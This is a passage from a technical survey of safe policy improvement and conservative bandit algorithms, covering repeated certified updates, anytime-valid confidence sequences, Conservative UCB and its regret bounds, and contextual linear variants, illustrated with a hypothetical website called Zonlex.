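If the level is halved every round, round 100 needs 24 times the data of a single test. Levels of δ/(k(k + 1)) in round k also add up to δ but shrink more slowly, so round 10 needs about 2.6 times the data of a single test and round 100 about 4.1 times. A company that knows it will run exactly ten rounds can use δ/10 in each, which takes only 1.8 times the data per round.

Some methods repeat the test without limiting the total error. In *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) train a neural-network policy for simulated robots and regularly compare it with the last accepted version. They run each version for ten episodes and switch if a t-test favours the new one at an error level between 0.1 and 0.2. On some tasks they test every 10,000 steps in a run of a million, so a level of 0.1 allows up to ten false passes on average.

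Even so, training was steadier and average performance was higher than with the standard method. Tessler and colleagues can accept such loose tests because a bad policy does no damage in a simulator. They can also run the new policy directly instead of relying on logged data.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

Companies also look at their data while a test is still running. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance, as *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) points out. If a new page is exactly as good as the old one and Zonlex checks an ordinary 95% bound after every visitor, chance will eventually push the bound above the baseline, and Zonlex will wrongly conclude that the new page is better.

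A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of them contain the true value. The company can then stop whenever it likes, including as soon as the lower bound exceeds the baseline.

One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler. To test the claim that a page earns at most 0.10 clicks per visit, the gambler starts with $1 and bets on results above 0.10 without going into debt. If the claim is true, no betting strategy has a positive expected profit, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Zonlex can check the balance after every visit and reject the claim at δ = 0.05 once the balance reaches $20. The lower confidence bound at any moment is the largest value rejected this way.

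*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applies betting to logged data from contextual bandits, in which each decision depends on some information about the visitor but does not affect later visitors. Its intervals are valid for finite samples, and in experiments they were not much wider than those of approximate methods valid only at a single sample size. The paper gives no theory of how quickly the intervals narrow. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences for logs in which the policy that collects the data changes over time, as it does in Daedalus. The analyst must still choose which policy to test in advance, because a confidence sequence protects only against checking too often.

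### Why later rounds take longer

The sample size needed to confirm a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so repeated improvements need more data as they get smaller. Suppose the best possible page earns 0.10 more per visit than Zonlex's old page, and each round closes half of the remaining gap. Each gain is then half the previous one and takes four times as much data to confirm.

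The table applies the earlier Hoeffding calculation to each round, with a 95% chance of passing each test.

| Round k | Gain over the previous policy | Trials with δ = 0.05 in every round | Trials with level δ/2^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 9,600 | 11,700 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 38,400 | 50,800 |
| 4 | 0.00625 | 153,600 | 219,000 |
| 5 | 0.003125 | 614,400 | 935,000 |

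With the same δ in every round, the five rounds take about 818,000 trials, and the last round accounts for 75% of them. With more rounds, the last would still account for about three quarters. The first round closes half of the gap with 0.3% of the trials. If the site gets 20,000 visits a day and sends 10% of them to the new page, round 1 takes a little over a day and round 5 takes about ten months. Dividing δ among the rounds increases the number of trials in round 5 by about half, much less than the fourfold increase from each halving of the gain.

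Many of these trials are needed because each policy is compared with its immediate predecessor. The fifth policy is about 0.097 better than the original page, and confirming that difference takes only about 640 trials. A fixed floor therefore keeps the number of trials low in later tests, but it allows a bad update to undo most of the earlier progress. Protecting that progress with a rising floor requires a rapidly growing number of trials.

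*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) compares the data needed to find the best policy with the data needed to find an improvement. It considers several types of people and two treatments. An improving policy must do better than giving everyone the first treatment and better than giving everyone the second. An algorithm may decline to answer, but when it answers, it may be wrong with probability at most δ.

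For both problems, they prove that 8σ² ln(2m/δ)/τ² observations per type and treatment are enough, where m is the number of types, σ is the largest standard deviation of the outcomes and τ is the size of the treatment effect to detect. They also prove lower bounds that grow as 1/τ². The problems differ in which types' effects determine τ. The learner must determine the right treatment for every type to find the best policy, so the sample size depends on the smallest effect. To find an improvement, the learner only needs to identify one type that clearly benefits and one that is clearly harmed.

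With ten types, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and effects of 0.10, the formula gives about 1,200 observations per type and treatment. If the effect for one type is only 0.01, identifying the best policy takes about 120,000, but finding an improvement still takes about 1,200. If one type's effect is exactly zero, no amount of data lets the learner identify the best policy with confidence. A company that waits to certify the best policy may wait forever, even though it could have deployed a certified improvement early on.

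Detecting that an improvement exists can take less data than finding a policy that achieves it. Bastani and colleagues construct a case with very many types of people, most of whom the treatment harms. With a single observation per type and treatment, the pattern across all types shows that some people benefit, but the data cannot show who they are. Suppose an algorithm that treats one type must also treat every type with stronger evidence of benefit, which is a natural condition. To find an improvement, it then needs more and more observations per type as the number of types grows. A company could use a test for whether an improvement exists to decide whether to collect more data after a candidate fails.

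### Certifying every update to a team of language models

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) presents IAPO, an algorithm that raises the performance floor after each accepted update and collects new test data in each round. It trains an orchestrator, a program that decides which language model or tool to call next and which earlier outputs to pass to it. In each round, IAPO proposes several updates of different sizes, none of which more than doubles the probability of any action. It then runs the current policy to collect new episodes and computes a lower confidence bound on each update's gain over that policy. IAPO makes the update with the highest bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise stops.

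Round k has an error level of δ/2^k, so with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted update in the series is an improvement. IAPO avoids the dependence that affects Daedalus2 because it fixes its candidates before it collects the test episodes.

As before, the number of episodes needed to guarantee detection grows with the inverse square of the gain. It also grows with the square of the largest possible importance-weighted term, which for D decisions is proportional to (1 + η)^D − 1, where η is the update size. With five decisions, this factor is 31 for the largest update, η = 1, and about 2.05 for η = 0.25. The larger update therefore needs about 230 times as many episodes to guarantee detection of the same gain. A larger update usually brings a larger gain, but even if the gain is four times as large, it still needs about 14 times as many episodes.

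Small steps also have a drawback when two changes help only together. On programming tasks, a tool that tests and repairs code is useless until another model has written a program. A version of IAPO that credited each decision separately never proposed this tool, and its accuracy on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, was 17 points lower. A learner that certifies one change at a time can get stuck in the same way, because neither change would pass the test alone.

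On small artificial tasks where Liu and Xiong could calculate every policy's true performance, IAPO accepted no harmful update in 6,000 validation runs. With language models, it matched or exceeded the strongest of fifteen published systems on each of five benchmarks at a similar cost, although it had a search tool that the other systems lacked. The language-model experiments ran only one round, starting from an orchestrator that chose at random. They are evidence that a single certified update can work from a weak baseline, but they do not test how IAPO performs once the gains become small.

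### Learning about policies that nobody runs

A learner that runs only its certified policy collects little information about alternatives. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) explain in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that importance weighting gives precise estimates for candidates that resemble the policy that generated the data, and noisy estimates for the rest. Similar candidates are therefore more likely to pass the test, and once deployed they produce similar data.

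The effect can be strong even in short episodes. Suppose the deployed policy chooses between actions A and B at each of five decisions, taking A with probability 0.9. The average squared weight is about 1.15 for a candidate that takes A with probability 0.95, but about 35,000 for a candidate that takes B with probability 0.9. If the logged policy had taken both actions equally often, the second candidate's average squared weight would be only 11.9. As a policy improves and favors one action more strongly, its data can therefore become less useful for finding the next improvement.

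Diverse Exploration deploys several certified policies at once. In each round, it learns one candidate from all the training data and the others from random resamples. It tests every candidate, deploys all that pass and divides the next batch of episodes equally among them. Many problems have several good policies that take quite different actions. On a grid, for example, an agent can often reach the goal equally quickly by going up first or right first.

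The equal split makes the variances of the estimates more even than picking one certified policy at random for the whole batch does, so fewer candidates are at a severe disadvantage merely because they differ from the policy in use. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does not reduce the average variance. It is also the best choice in the worst case if the learner does not know which candidates it will test next.

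They compared Diverse Exploration with a version that deploys one policy per round, much like Daedalus2. On a 4 × 4 gridworld with 40 episodes per round, Diverse Exploration took 16 rounds on average to certify an optimal policy and succeeded in all 50 runs. The single-policy version took 22 rounds and failed in five runs. Diverse Exploration's total return during learning was about 12% higher on the gridworld, 5% higher on Mountain Car, and 3% higher on Acrobot, a task in which a jointed arm must swing itself upward.

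Diverse Exploration gives a weaker guarantee than a single test does. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the expected share of bad policies among those that pass. If the limit is 5% and 20 policies pass, one of them may be bad on average. A new policy only has to meet a lower confidence bound on the performance of the policies in use, so it can be slightly worse than they are. Observed error rates were still well below 5%.

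Cohen and colleagues also note that good policies tend to become fewer and more alike as performance approaches the optimum. Diversity therefore helps least in the final rounds, which need the most data.

### When the environment changes between rounds

The environment can also change over a long series of rounds. Suppose a new page's true gain over the old one was 0.05 in June, 0.03 in July and 0.01 in August, and will be −0.01 in September. A test that weights the three months equally estimates a gain of 0.03 and may deploy the new page just as it becomes worse.

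In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), Chandak, Jordan and colleagues test a forecast of future performance instead. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses importance weighting to estimate how the candidate and the baseline would each have performed in every past episode. It fits a smooth curve to each series of estimates and extends the curve to a future episode. SPIN deploys the candidate only if a lower bound on the candidate's forecast exceeds an upper bound on the baseline's. Each bound has error level δ/2.

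SPIN measures the uncertainty of a forecast with the wild bootstrap. This method takes the difference between each past estimate and the fitted curve, randomly reverses the sign of about half of these differences, and adds them back to the curve. It then fits a new curve to the altered data. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance. The method works with a single history and allows some episodes to be noisier than others, but its intervals approach the stated confidence only as the number of episodes grows.

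Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a similar test that assumes a stable environment. In one simulation, a system recommended products to a user whose interests changed with the seasons. The baseline was nearly optimal at the start, and the permitted failure rate was 5%.

| Speed of change | Failures, stable-environment test | Failures, SPIN | Gain over baseline, stable-environment test | Gain over baseline, SPIN |
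|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The stable-environment test failed most often when change was slowest, contrary to the common belief that slow change does little harm. Faster change made the estimates noisier, so the test reached the confidence level required for deployment less often and kept the baseline instead. SPIN reduced the failures considerably, but its failure rate still exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds. It also gained less than the stable-environment test when nothing changed, because estimating a trend takes more data than estimating an average.

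SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the system's own actions do not cause the change. It does not protect against sudden changes, such as a competitor's launch or damage to a robot. Chandak and colleagues also reuse test data across rounds, as Daedalus2 does, and judge the resulting error negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a stable environment.

More recent methods make different assumptions about the future. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for ordering stock. At each update, the system replays past demand to calculate what each rule would have cost, and keeps a reference rule unless a confidence interval shows that another is better. The guarantee holds only if a rule's gain in the replay carries over to future demand. Huang and colleagues state this condition and acknowledge that past and future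 performance may differ.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, avoid a new test in each round by certifying in advance a region of policies that meet given safety constraints on an earlier task. They then move any update that falls outside the region back into it. A policy counts as safe if it meets those constraints, whatever its return. They demonstrated the method on small gridworlds. The certificate covers only the earlier task, so an update can stay within the region and still perform worse than the old policy on the new task.

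## 2016: exploring within a loss budget

Daedalus and its successors periodically decide whether to deploy a new policy. Wu and colleagues' conservative bandits instead keep the learner's total loss within a limit after every round. The learner has one baseline arm, which is always available, and K alternatives whose rewards are initially unknown.

### The constraint and the budget

Let μ0 be the baseline's average reward and μi that of alternative i, all between 0 and 1 and fixed over time. After every round t, the average rewards of the arms played in rounds 1 to t must add up to at least (1 − α)μ0t. The budget is the amount by which this sum exceeds the minimum. The probability that the learner ever breaks the constraint must be at most δ.

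If μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the minimum rises by 0.45 per round. A round on the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget, and one on an arm with mean 0.6 adds 0.15. An arm with mean 0.4 takes away 0.05, and an arm that gives no reward takes away 0.45.

The constraint applies to average rewards, so it limits only the losses that come from Zonlex's choice of arms, not those due to noise. If each round on the baseline gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the total over 100 rounds will be below 45 about 14% of the time, even with no experiments. Zonlex's actual revenue can therefore fall more than 10% below normal for a while.

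### Meeting the constraint only at the end

An earlier approach protects the total reward at a single point, after n rounds. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, studies learners that favor one of K arms, as a company might favor its existing strategy. He measures regret against each arm separately. If the worst-case regret against the favored arm is B, the worst-case regret against some other arm must be at least of order nK/B. With two arms and a million rounds, a learner that treats the arms equally can hold both regrets to about 1,000, ignoring constants. Lowering one to 100 raises the other to about 10,000.

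Unbalanced MOSS gives each arm a score and plays the arm with the highest. The score is the arm's observed average plus a bonus for having little data, minus a fixed handicap that is small for the favored arm and larger for the others. With the right settings, the expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1 − α)μ0n.

The total can still fall well below the minimum before the period ends. A company with steady revenue earns 10% of its annual revenue in about five weeks, so a learner allowed to lose 10% could earn nothing for the first five weeks, match the baseline for the rest of the year and meet the constraint on December 31. Wu and colleagues point out that Unbalanced MOSS explores too much early on and that its guarantee holds only in expectation.

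### BudgetFirst

The simplest way to meet the constraint at every moment is to use the old page first and experiment later. If Zonlex plans for five years and shows its old page for the first four and a half, it has earned 90% of what the old page would earn in five years. It can then experiment freely for the last six months, but it has little time left to profit from what it learns.

BudgetFirst saves less by using a known regret bound for UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard bandit algorithm. In each round, UCB computes an upper bound on every arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest bound. An arm's bound can be high because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely tried it, so UCB explores uncertain arms and drops the bad ones. With high probability, its regret over n rounds is at most of order √(Kn), ignoring logarithms.

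BudgetFirst plays the baseline until the budget covers UCB's worst-case regret, then runs UCB with no further checks. Each baseline round adds αμ0 to the budget, so the waiting time is the worst-case regret divided by αμ0. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that regret is √(Kn), or 2,000 with four alternatives and a million rounds. If αμ0 is 0.05, BudgetFirst waits 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 rounds before its first experiment. If the best alternative's mean reward is 0.1 higher than the baseline's, waiting adds 4,000 to the regret, which is twice UCB's worst-case regret.

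In general, the wait can multiply the worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ0), or 20 in this example. Much of the saving is unnecessary because UCB loses as much as 2,000 only on the hardest problems, and it spreads that loss over the whole run.

### Conservative UCB

The main algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, checks the budget in every round and starts exploring as soon as it can afford a single pull. In round t, it does the following:

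1. It sets both the upper and the lower bound for the baseline to μ0, which it knows.
2. For each alternative, it computes the average observed reward and adds and subtracts a confidence radius. It raises any negative lower bound to zero. An arm it has never tried has a lower bound of zero and an infinite upper bound.
3. It picks the arm with the highest upper bound, as UCB would.
4. It computes a lower bound on what the budget would be after playing that arm. To do this, it credits every past round with the current lower bound of the arm played in that round, adds the lower bound of the new arm, and subtracts (1 − α)μ0t.
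5. If the result is zero or more, it plays the new arm. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

The constraint holds whenever the confidence intervals are correct, because the algorithm plays an alternative only if the true budget is sure to stay non-negative, and a baseline round always increases the true budget.

The intervals must be correct at every sample size, like the confidence sequences used to monitor a running test. A simple radius for an arm with s pulls is

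√( 2 ln(Ks³/δ) / s ).

This assumes noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. The factor s³ spreads the permitted error over all possible sample sizes. Summing the error probabilities in both directions gives about 2.4δ instead of δ, so a strict guarantee needs a slightly wider radius. In the example below, this would increase the number of pulls by about 3%.

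If the baseline is the best arm, every alternative's upper bound eventually falls below μ0. Conservative UCB then plays the baseline in every later round and incurs no further regret.

### Paying for one unknown arm

With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, nine baseline rounds build up a budget of 0.45. An untried arm has a lower bound of zero, so one pull uses all of it. Conservative UCB therefore starts by using one round in ten for unknown arms, the same share as a 10% A/B test. The share can grow later because Conservative UCB re-estimates the value of all past pulls every round.

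The table shows one of four alternative arms, with a true mean of 0.6 and δ = 0.0001. Its values are calculated with an observed average of exactly 0.6 and exclude the budget used by the other three arms. The budget used is the number of pulls times the difference between 0.45 and the current lower bound.

| Pulls of the arm | Confidence radius | Lower bound | Budget used | Baseline rounds needed to cover it |
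|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0 | 45 | 900 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 84 | 1,680 |
| 800 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 101 | 2,030 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 65 | 1,310 |
| 3,100 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

For about the first 140 pulls, the lower bound is zero and each pull uses 0.45 of the budget. After that, each new pull also raises the reward credited to all the earlier ones. From about 800 pulls on, this effect is large enough that another pull increases the computed budget, even though the lower bound is only 0.32. After about 3,100 pulls, the lower bound reaches 0.45, which covers what each pull uses.

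At its peak, the loss counted against the arm takes about 2,000 baseline rounds to cover. If the algorithm permanently counted each of the 3,100 pulls as a loss of 0.45, covering them would take 27,900 baseline rounds. Every pull of this arm actually added 0.15, so the true budget was never at risk, and the 2,000 baseline rounds were needed only because the arm's true mean was unknown.

The number of pulls depends heavily on the noise assumption. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality justifies a radius half as large, and about 670 pulls are enough. Wu and colleagues also give a more complicated radius that performs better in practice.

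As another improvement, they suggest that when the budget is too low to explore, the algorithm can play the arm with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the baseline, since that arm may by then be better. If the confidence intervals are correct, this never uses more of the budget than playing the baseline would. They argue that it reduces the regret by at most a constant factor.

### How much regret caution adds

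With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Conservative UCB over n rounds is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0),

where L is 2 ln(Kn³/δ) for the simple radius. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB and the second is the price of the constraint. For BudgetFirst, by contrast, 1/(αμ0) multiplies a term that grows with √n. In Conservative UCB's bound, the price grows only logarithmically with n, through L. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) removes even this growth for rewards that depend linearly on known features.

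The proof counts how often the algorithm plays each arm. Let Δi be the gap between arm i and the best arm, and Ti the number of times the algorithm plays it. The algorithm plays a worse alternative only while that arm's upper bound is at least as high as the best arm's true average. This requires Δi to be at most twice the radius, so

Ti ≤ 4L/Δi² + 1.

For the baseline, the proof looks at the last round in which the algorithm played it. Unless the baseline is itself the best arm, this happened because the computed budget would otherwise have been negative. Everything that the earlier baseline rounds had added must therefore have been less than what the alternatives had used, apart from a small constant:

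αμ0T0 < 1 + Σi [ Ti((1 − α)μ0 − μi) + √(LTi) ].

Each term in the sum has an upper bound. If an arm's mean reward is below the required (1 − α)μ0, the first inequality limits how often the algorithm plays it. If the mean reward is above that level by an amount a, the term is −aTi + √(LTi), which rises to a maximum of L/(4a) and then falls, like the budget used in the table. For a = 0.15 and the value of the logarithm after 800 pulls, L/(4a) is about 102, close to the 101 in the table.

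Adding up these limits and dividing by αμ0 gives an upper bound on the number of baseline rounds, each of which adds Δ0 to the regret. Because the count includes the last baseline round, the bound holds for the whole run.

The resulting bound is very loose. Wu and colleagues ran simulations of 10,000 rounds with one alternative at a mean reward of 0.6 and three at 0.4. For that problem, their theorem with the simple radius gives an upper bound of about 230,000 baseline rounds, so it does not rule out playing the baseline every time. The theorem describes how regret grows in long runs and is little help in predicting the regret of a short one.

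### What no algorithm can avoid

Wu and colleagues also prove that some regret from the constraint is unavoidable. Any algorithm that meets the constraint in expectation has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least

max { K/(51.5αμ0), √(Kn)/7.2 }.

To see where the first term comes from, suppose every alternative is worse than the baseline by Δ, except that one might be better by Δ. Finding out takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls per arm. If all the alternatives are worse, each pull loses Δ, so checking K arms loses about K/Δ. The constraint allows a total loss of αμ0n, so if Δ is smaller than about K/(αμ0n), the learner can't check every arm thoroughly without exceeding this budget. If it neglects the better arm, it forgoes Δ per round, which adds up to about K/(αμ0) over n rounds.

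Lattimore's trade-off leads to the same expression. If a learner may lose at most B = αμ0n to the baseline, then nK/B = K/(αμ0). In his proof the learner does not know the baseline's average, but the newer bound holds even if the learner knows it.

The first term exceeds the second only when αμ0 is of order √(K/n) or less. For four alternatives and a million rounds, √(K/n) is 0.002, while αμ0 in the running example is 0.05. In the lower bound, the term for learning which arm is best is about 279, and the term for the constraint is less than 2. Over a long run, a constraint with a 10% allowance therefore need not add much to the worst-case regret.

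The upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors, which are large here. With the simple radius and δ = 0.0001, L is about 104 for a million rounds. In the upper bound, the term due to the constraint becomes the larger one once αμ0 falls below about 0.02, or α below about 4% if μ0 is 0.5. If α is as small as 1/n, the total allowance does not grow with n, and learning becomes hopeless.

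The lower bound relies on the constraint only in the last round. Requiring it in every round therefore does not change how the worst-case regret grows when rewards are stochastic, meaning each arm has a fixed average. In practice, enforcing the constraint in early rounds still adds some regret because it delays exploration.

### When caution is cheap

Each baseline round adds Δ0, the gap between the baseline and the best arm, to the regret, so waiting adds little regret if the baseline is nearly optimal. In the running example, the best arm has a mean of 0.6, and covering it takes about 2,000 baseline rounds that each add 0.1, for a total regret of about 200. If the best arm had a mean of 0.501, its lower bound would take longer to reach 0.45, and covering it would take about 7,300 baseline rounds, but each would add only 0.001, for a total of about 7.

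Clearly bad alternatives also help because the algorithm soon stops playing them. Caution sacrifices the most reward when the baseline is poor and several alternatives are close to the best, since the learner must distinguish between good arms while it keeps returning to a bad one. A company whose engineers have tuned a page for years has less to lose from waiting and less to gain from learning.

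### When the baseline's average is unknown

If a company doesn't know exactly what its baseline earns, Conservative UCB needs a confidence interval for the baseline too. The uncertainty affects both the credit for past baseline rounds and the minimum, and handling these separately would shrink the computed budget more than necessary. Suppose the algorithm has played the baseline in 800 of 1,000 rounds and the confidence radius for the baseline's average reward is 0.05. Using the lower bound for the credit and the upper bound for the minimum would reduce the computed budget by 800 × 0.05 + 900 × 0.05 = 85.

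Wu and colleagues subtract the reward from baseline rounds from the required minimum before they apply a bound. The 800 baseline rounds cancel 800 of the 900 units of baseline reward in that minimum, so uncertainty about μ0 affects only the remaining 100 and reduces the budget by 5. The same cancellation helps when an offline test bounds the difference between two policies. If the algorithm has played the baseline in at least 90% of rounds, those rounds meet the constraint by themselves, whatever μ0 is.

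This change raises the main constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7, so not knowing the baseline's average makes little difference to the bound.

### Simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on a baseline with a mean of 0.5 and alternatives with means of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. They averaged the results over about 4,000 runs for each setting. In one experiment, they ran 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. In the other, they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the number of rounds.

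With α at 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. The version that had to learn the baseline's average did somewhat worse than the version that knew it. Unbalanced MOSS had low regret because it could explore early, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds.

These experiments measure how much caution reduces reward on a problem where exploration carried little risk. Playing the four alternatives equally often would earn 0.45 per round on average, exactly the required minimum for α = 0.1. The worst arm falls only 0.05 short of that minimum. An alternative that earned close to nothing, like a web page that does not load, would have tested the protection against losses better.

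### When rewards follow no fixed pattern

The confidence intervals depend on each arm having a fixed average reward. In the adversarial setting, rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, as if an opponent who knew the algorithm had chosen them. An arm's past rewards then don't predict its next one, and the learner has to randomize so the opponent can't predict its choice.

Wu and colleagues keep the baseline's reward fixed at μ0 and let the other arms' rewards vary between 0 and 1. Their strategy runs any standard algorithm for adversarial bandits that has a suitable regret guarantee. Before each round, it checks whether the total reward so far would still meet the minimum if the next reward were zero. If not, it plays the baseline. The check uses rewards the learner has actually received, so the constraint holds with certainty.

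The added regret is larger and scales with 1/(αμ0)² instead of 1/(αμ0), which is 400 instead of 20 in the running example. Baseline rounds become unnecessary once the accumulated allowance αμ0t exceeds the standard algorithm's regret, which is of order √(Kt). This happens after about K/(αμ0)² rounds, and the proof counts each of them as a full unit of regret. With the published constants and logarithms, four alternatives and δ = 0.0001, the bound on the added regret over a million rounds is about 160 million. The regret can't exceed a million, so the bound is useless at that length.

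Wu and colleagues leave open whether the square reflects a weak algorithm, a loose proof or a harder problem. Lattimore gives an algorithm for adversarial bandits whose regret is only of order K/(αμ0), up to a logarithmic factor, when its allowed loss to the baseline is αμ0n. But that limit applies only to the expected total loss at the end. If the square is necessary, a likely reason is that the constraint must hold in every round.

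### Baselines that already explore

A fixed percentage can allow a large total loss. With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the constraint permits a loss of 50,000 over a million rounds. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) both criticize conservative methods because the permitted loss grows in proportion to time. This criticism of the constraint is fair, but the algorithms of Wu and colleagues eventually lose much less than the constraint permits, because their regret grows only as √n in long runs, ignoring logarithms.

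Müller and colleagues aim to keep the expected loss relative to the baseline below a constant, however long the run. If the learner sees the rewards of all actions in every round, older methods achieve this with almost no drawback. Lattimore showed that a bandit learner can't do the same when the baseline always plays one arm. To keep its loss constant, the learner can almost never try another arm, so it may miss a better one and lose an amount proportional to the number of rounds, n.

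A baseline that randomizes over all actions avoids this problem. Let q be the smallest probability with which it plays any action. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy plays each move a third of the time, so q = 1/3. Following such a baseline produces data about every action, and the importance-weighted estimates stay bounded because each action is played with probability at least q.

Their algorithm follows a learner with probability λ and the baseline otherwise. It starts with λ = 1/R, where R is an upper bound on the learner's regret and is of order √n/q. For 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, R is about 445. When the algorithm estimates that the baseline has done worse than the best fixed action by more than 2R, it doubles λ, restarts the learner and begins a new phase.

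Successive phases can lose at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the baseline, because λR doubles each time. A phase ends early only if the baseline has fallen more than 2R behind the best action. The learner is at most R behind that action, so it has beaten the baseline by at least R, and the mixture has gained at least λR. If the first three phases have ended, they have gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the fourth can lose at most 8. The expected loss to the baseline therefore never exceeds 1. The regret relative to the best fixed action is of order √n/q, ignoring logarithms. No algorithm with a constant loss to the baseline can do better than order √(n/q) in long runs.

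Müller and colleagues tested this on Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game, over 1,000 rounds, repeated five times. Neither their algorithm nor the equilibrium strategy lost money against any of the algorithms tested, while a standard learning algorithm did. Against an opponent who always bluffed with the lowest card, the equilibrium strategy won nothing extra, while their algorithm played safely at first and then exploited the opponent almost as well as possible.

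A company can randomize its baseline too, but the guarantee does not cover the reward lost by randomizing. Suppose Zonlex shows its old page to 90% of visitors and each of four alternatives to 2.5%. If the old page earns 0.5 and the alternatives earn nothing, this baseline earns 0.45. A loss of at most 1 relative to 0.45 per round is still a loss of about 10% relative to the old page, as in an A/B test that never ends.

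*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the approach to choices made up of several parts, such as a route made up of roads. The learner sees the delay on each road it takes. The baseline has to use every road with positive probability, but it need not use every route. If it alternates between a route with roads 1 and 2 and a route with roads 2 and 3, the learner can estimate the delay on a route with roads 1 and 3 without ever taking it.

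Their algorithm, DUET, does not need the length of the run as an input. It doubles λ when the baseline is doing badly enough, as before. When the learner's estimated regret exceeds a threshold, DUET also doubles the threshold and restarts with a small λ. Each threshold adds a bounded expected loss relative to the baseline, and the number of thresholds grows with the logarithm of n, so the total loss does too.

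For the randomized Zonlex baseline, with q = 0.025, the bound on this loss is 60 over a million rounds. The regret relative to the best fixed action is of order √n in the adversarial setting. In the stochastic setting, it grows only as a power of ln n if one action is strictly best. Hu and colleagues achieve both with an algorithm that does not require the setting to be specified in advance. The adversarial bound includes a cubed factor, 30³ = 27,000 in this example, so it is informative only for extremely long runs unless its unspecified constant is tiny.

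Hu and colleagues also prove that the baseline needs some randomization. If it always plays the same one of two arms, an algorithm whose loss to the baseline grows only as ln n can have regret of at least order n/ln n relative to the other arm. Their guarantee relative to the baseline holds in expectation at each point in time, whereas Wu and colleagues' guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, with high probability or, in the adversarial case, with certainty. Because the newer guarantees require a baseline that explores, they do not show whether the 1/(αμ0)² penalty is unavoidable for a company with a single fixed page when rewards are adversarial.

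## 2017 to 2026: context, uncertain baselines and stricter constraints

Conservative UCB learns about each arm separately. If Zonlex can combine three headlines, four pictures and five layouts, it has 60 possible pages, and the algorithm has to use part of its budget on each one. The algorithm also ignores who the visitor is. Later algorithms share data between similar actions and adapt to the visitor. Researchers have also changed what the constraint counts and how often the learner must meet it.

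### Rewards that depend on features

In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe each action by a feature vector φ of d numbers. The action's expected reward is the inner product ⟨θ, φ⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries, where θ is a fixed but unknown vector. Suppose every page earns 0.5, a video adds 0.1 and long text subtracts 0.2. Then θ = (0.5, 0.1, −0.2), and a page with both has φ = (1, 1, 1) and an expected reward of 0.4. The learner can estimate this reward without ever showing that page, using pages that have at most one of the two. Features can also describe the visitor, so the baseline can be a policy that shows different pages to different people.

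The learner estimates θ by least squares and draws a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ in every round. It is narrow in directions the learner has tested often and long in the others. For any feature vector x, it gives the lower confidence bound

⟨θ̂, x⟩ − β√(xᵀV⁻¹x),

where θ̂ is the estimate. The matrix V adds up φφᵀ over past rounds, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and so records which combinations of features the learner has tried. The factor β sets the confidence level and grows roughly as √d. After a hundred rounds on one action, the margin for that action is about β/10.

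The algorithm, CLUCB, does the following in each round:

1. It finds the action with the highest reward under any θ in the ellipsoid.
2. It computes the lowest total that this action and all earlier non-baseline actions could have, using the same θ for all of them.
3. It adds the known rewards of past baseline rounds. If the sum meets the required minimum, it plays the new action, and otherwise it plays the baseline.

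Using one θ for the whole total lets some errors cancel. Suppose a feature is +1 for a blue button and −1 for a green one. After the same number of rounds with each color, uncertainty about the effect of button color cancels in the total. Conservative UCB, by contrast, would subtract a separate margin for each page.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over n rounds is at most of order

d√n + d²Δ_h / (αr(αr + Δ_l)),

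ignoring logarithms. Here r is the baseline's lowest expected reward in any round, and Δ_h and Δ_l are the largest and smallest gaps between the baseline and the best action. The first term is the regret of ordinary linear UCB. The second is the price of the constraint, which does not depend on n.

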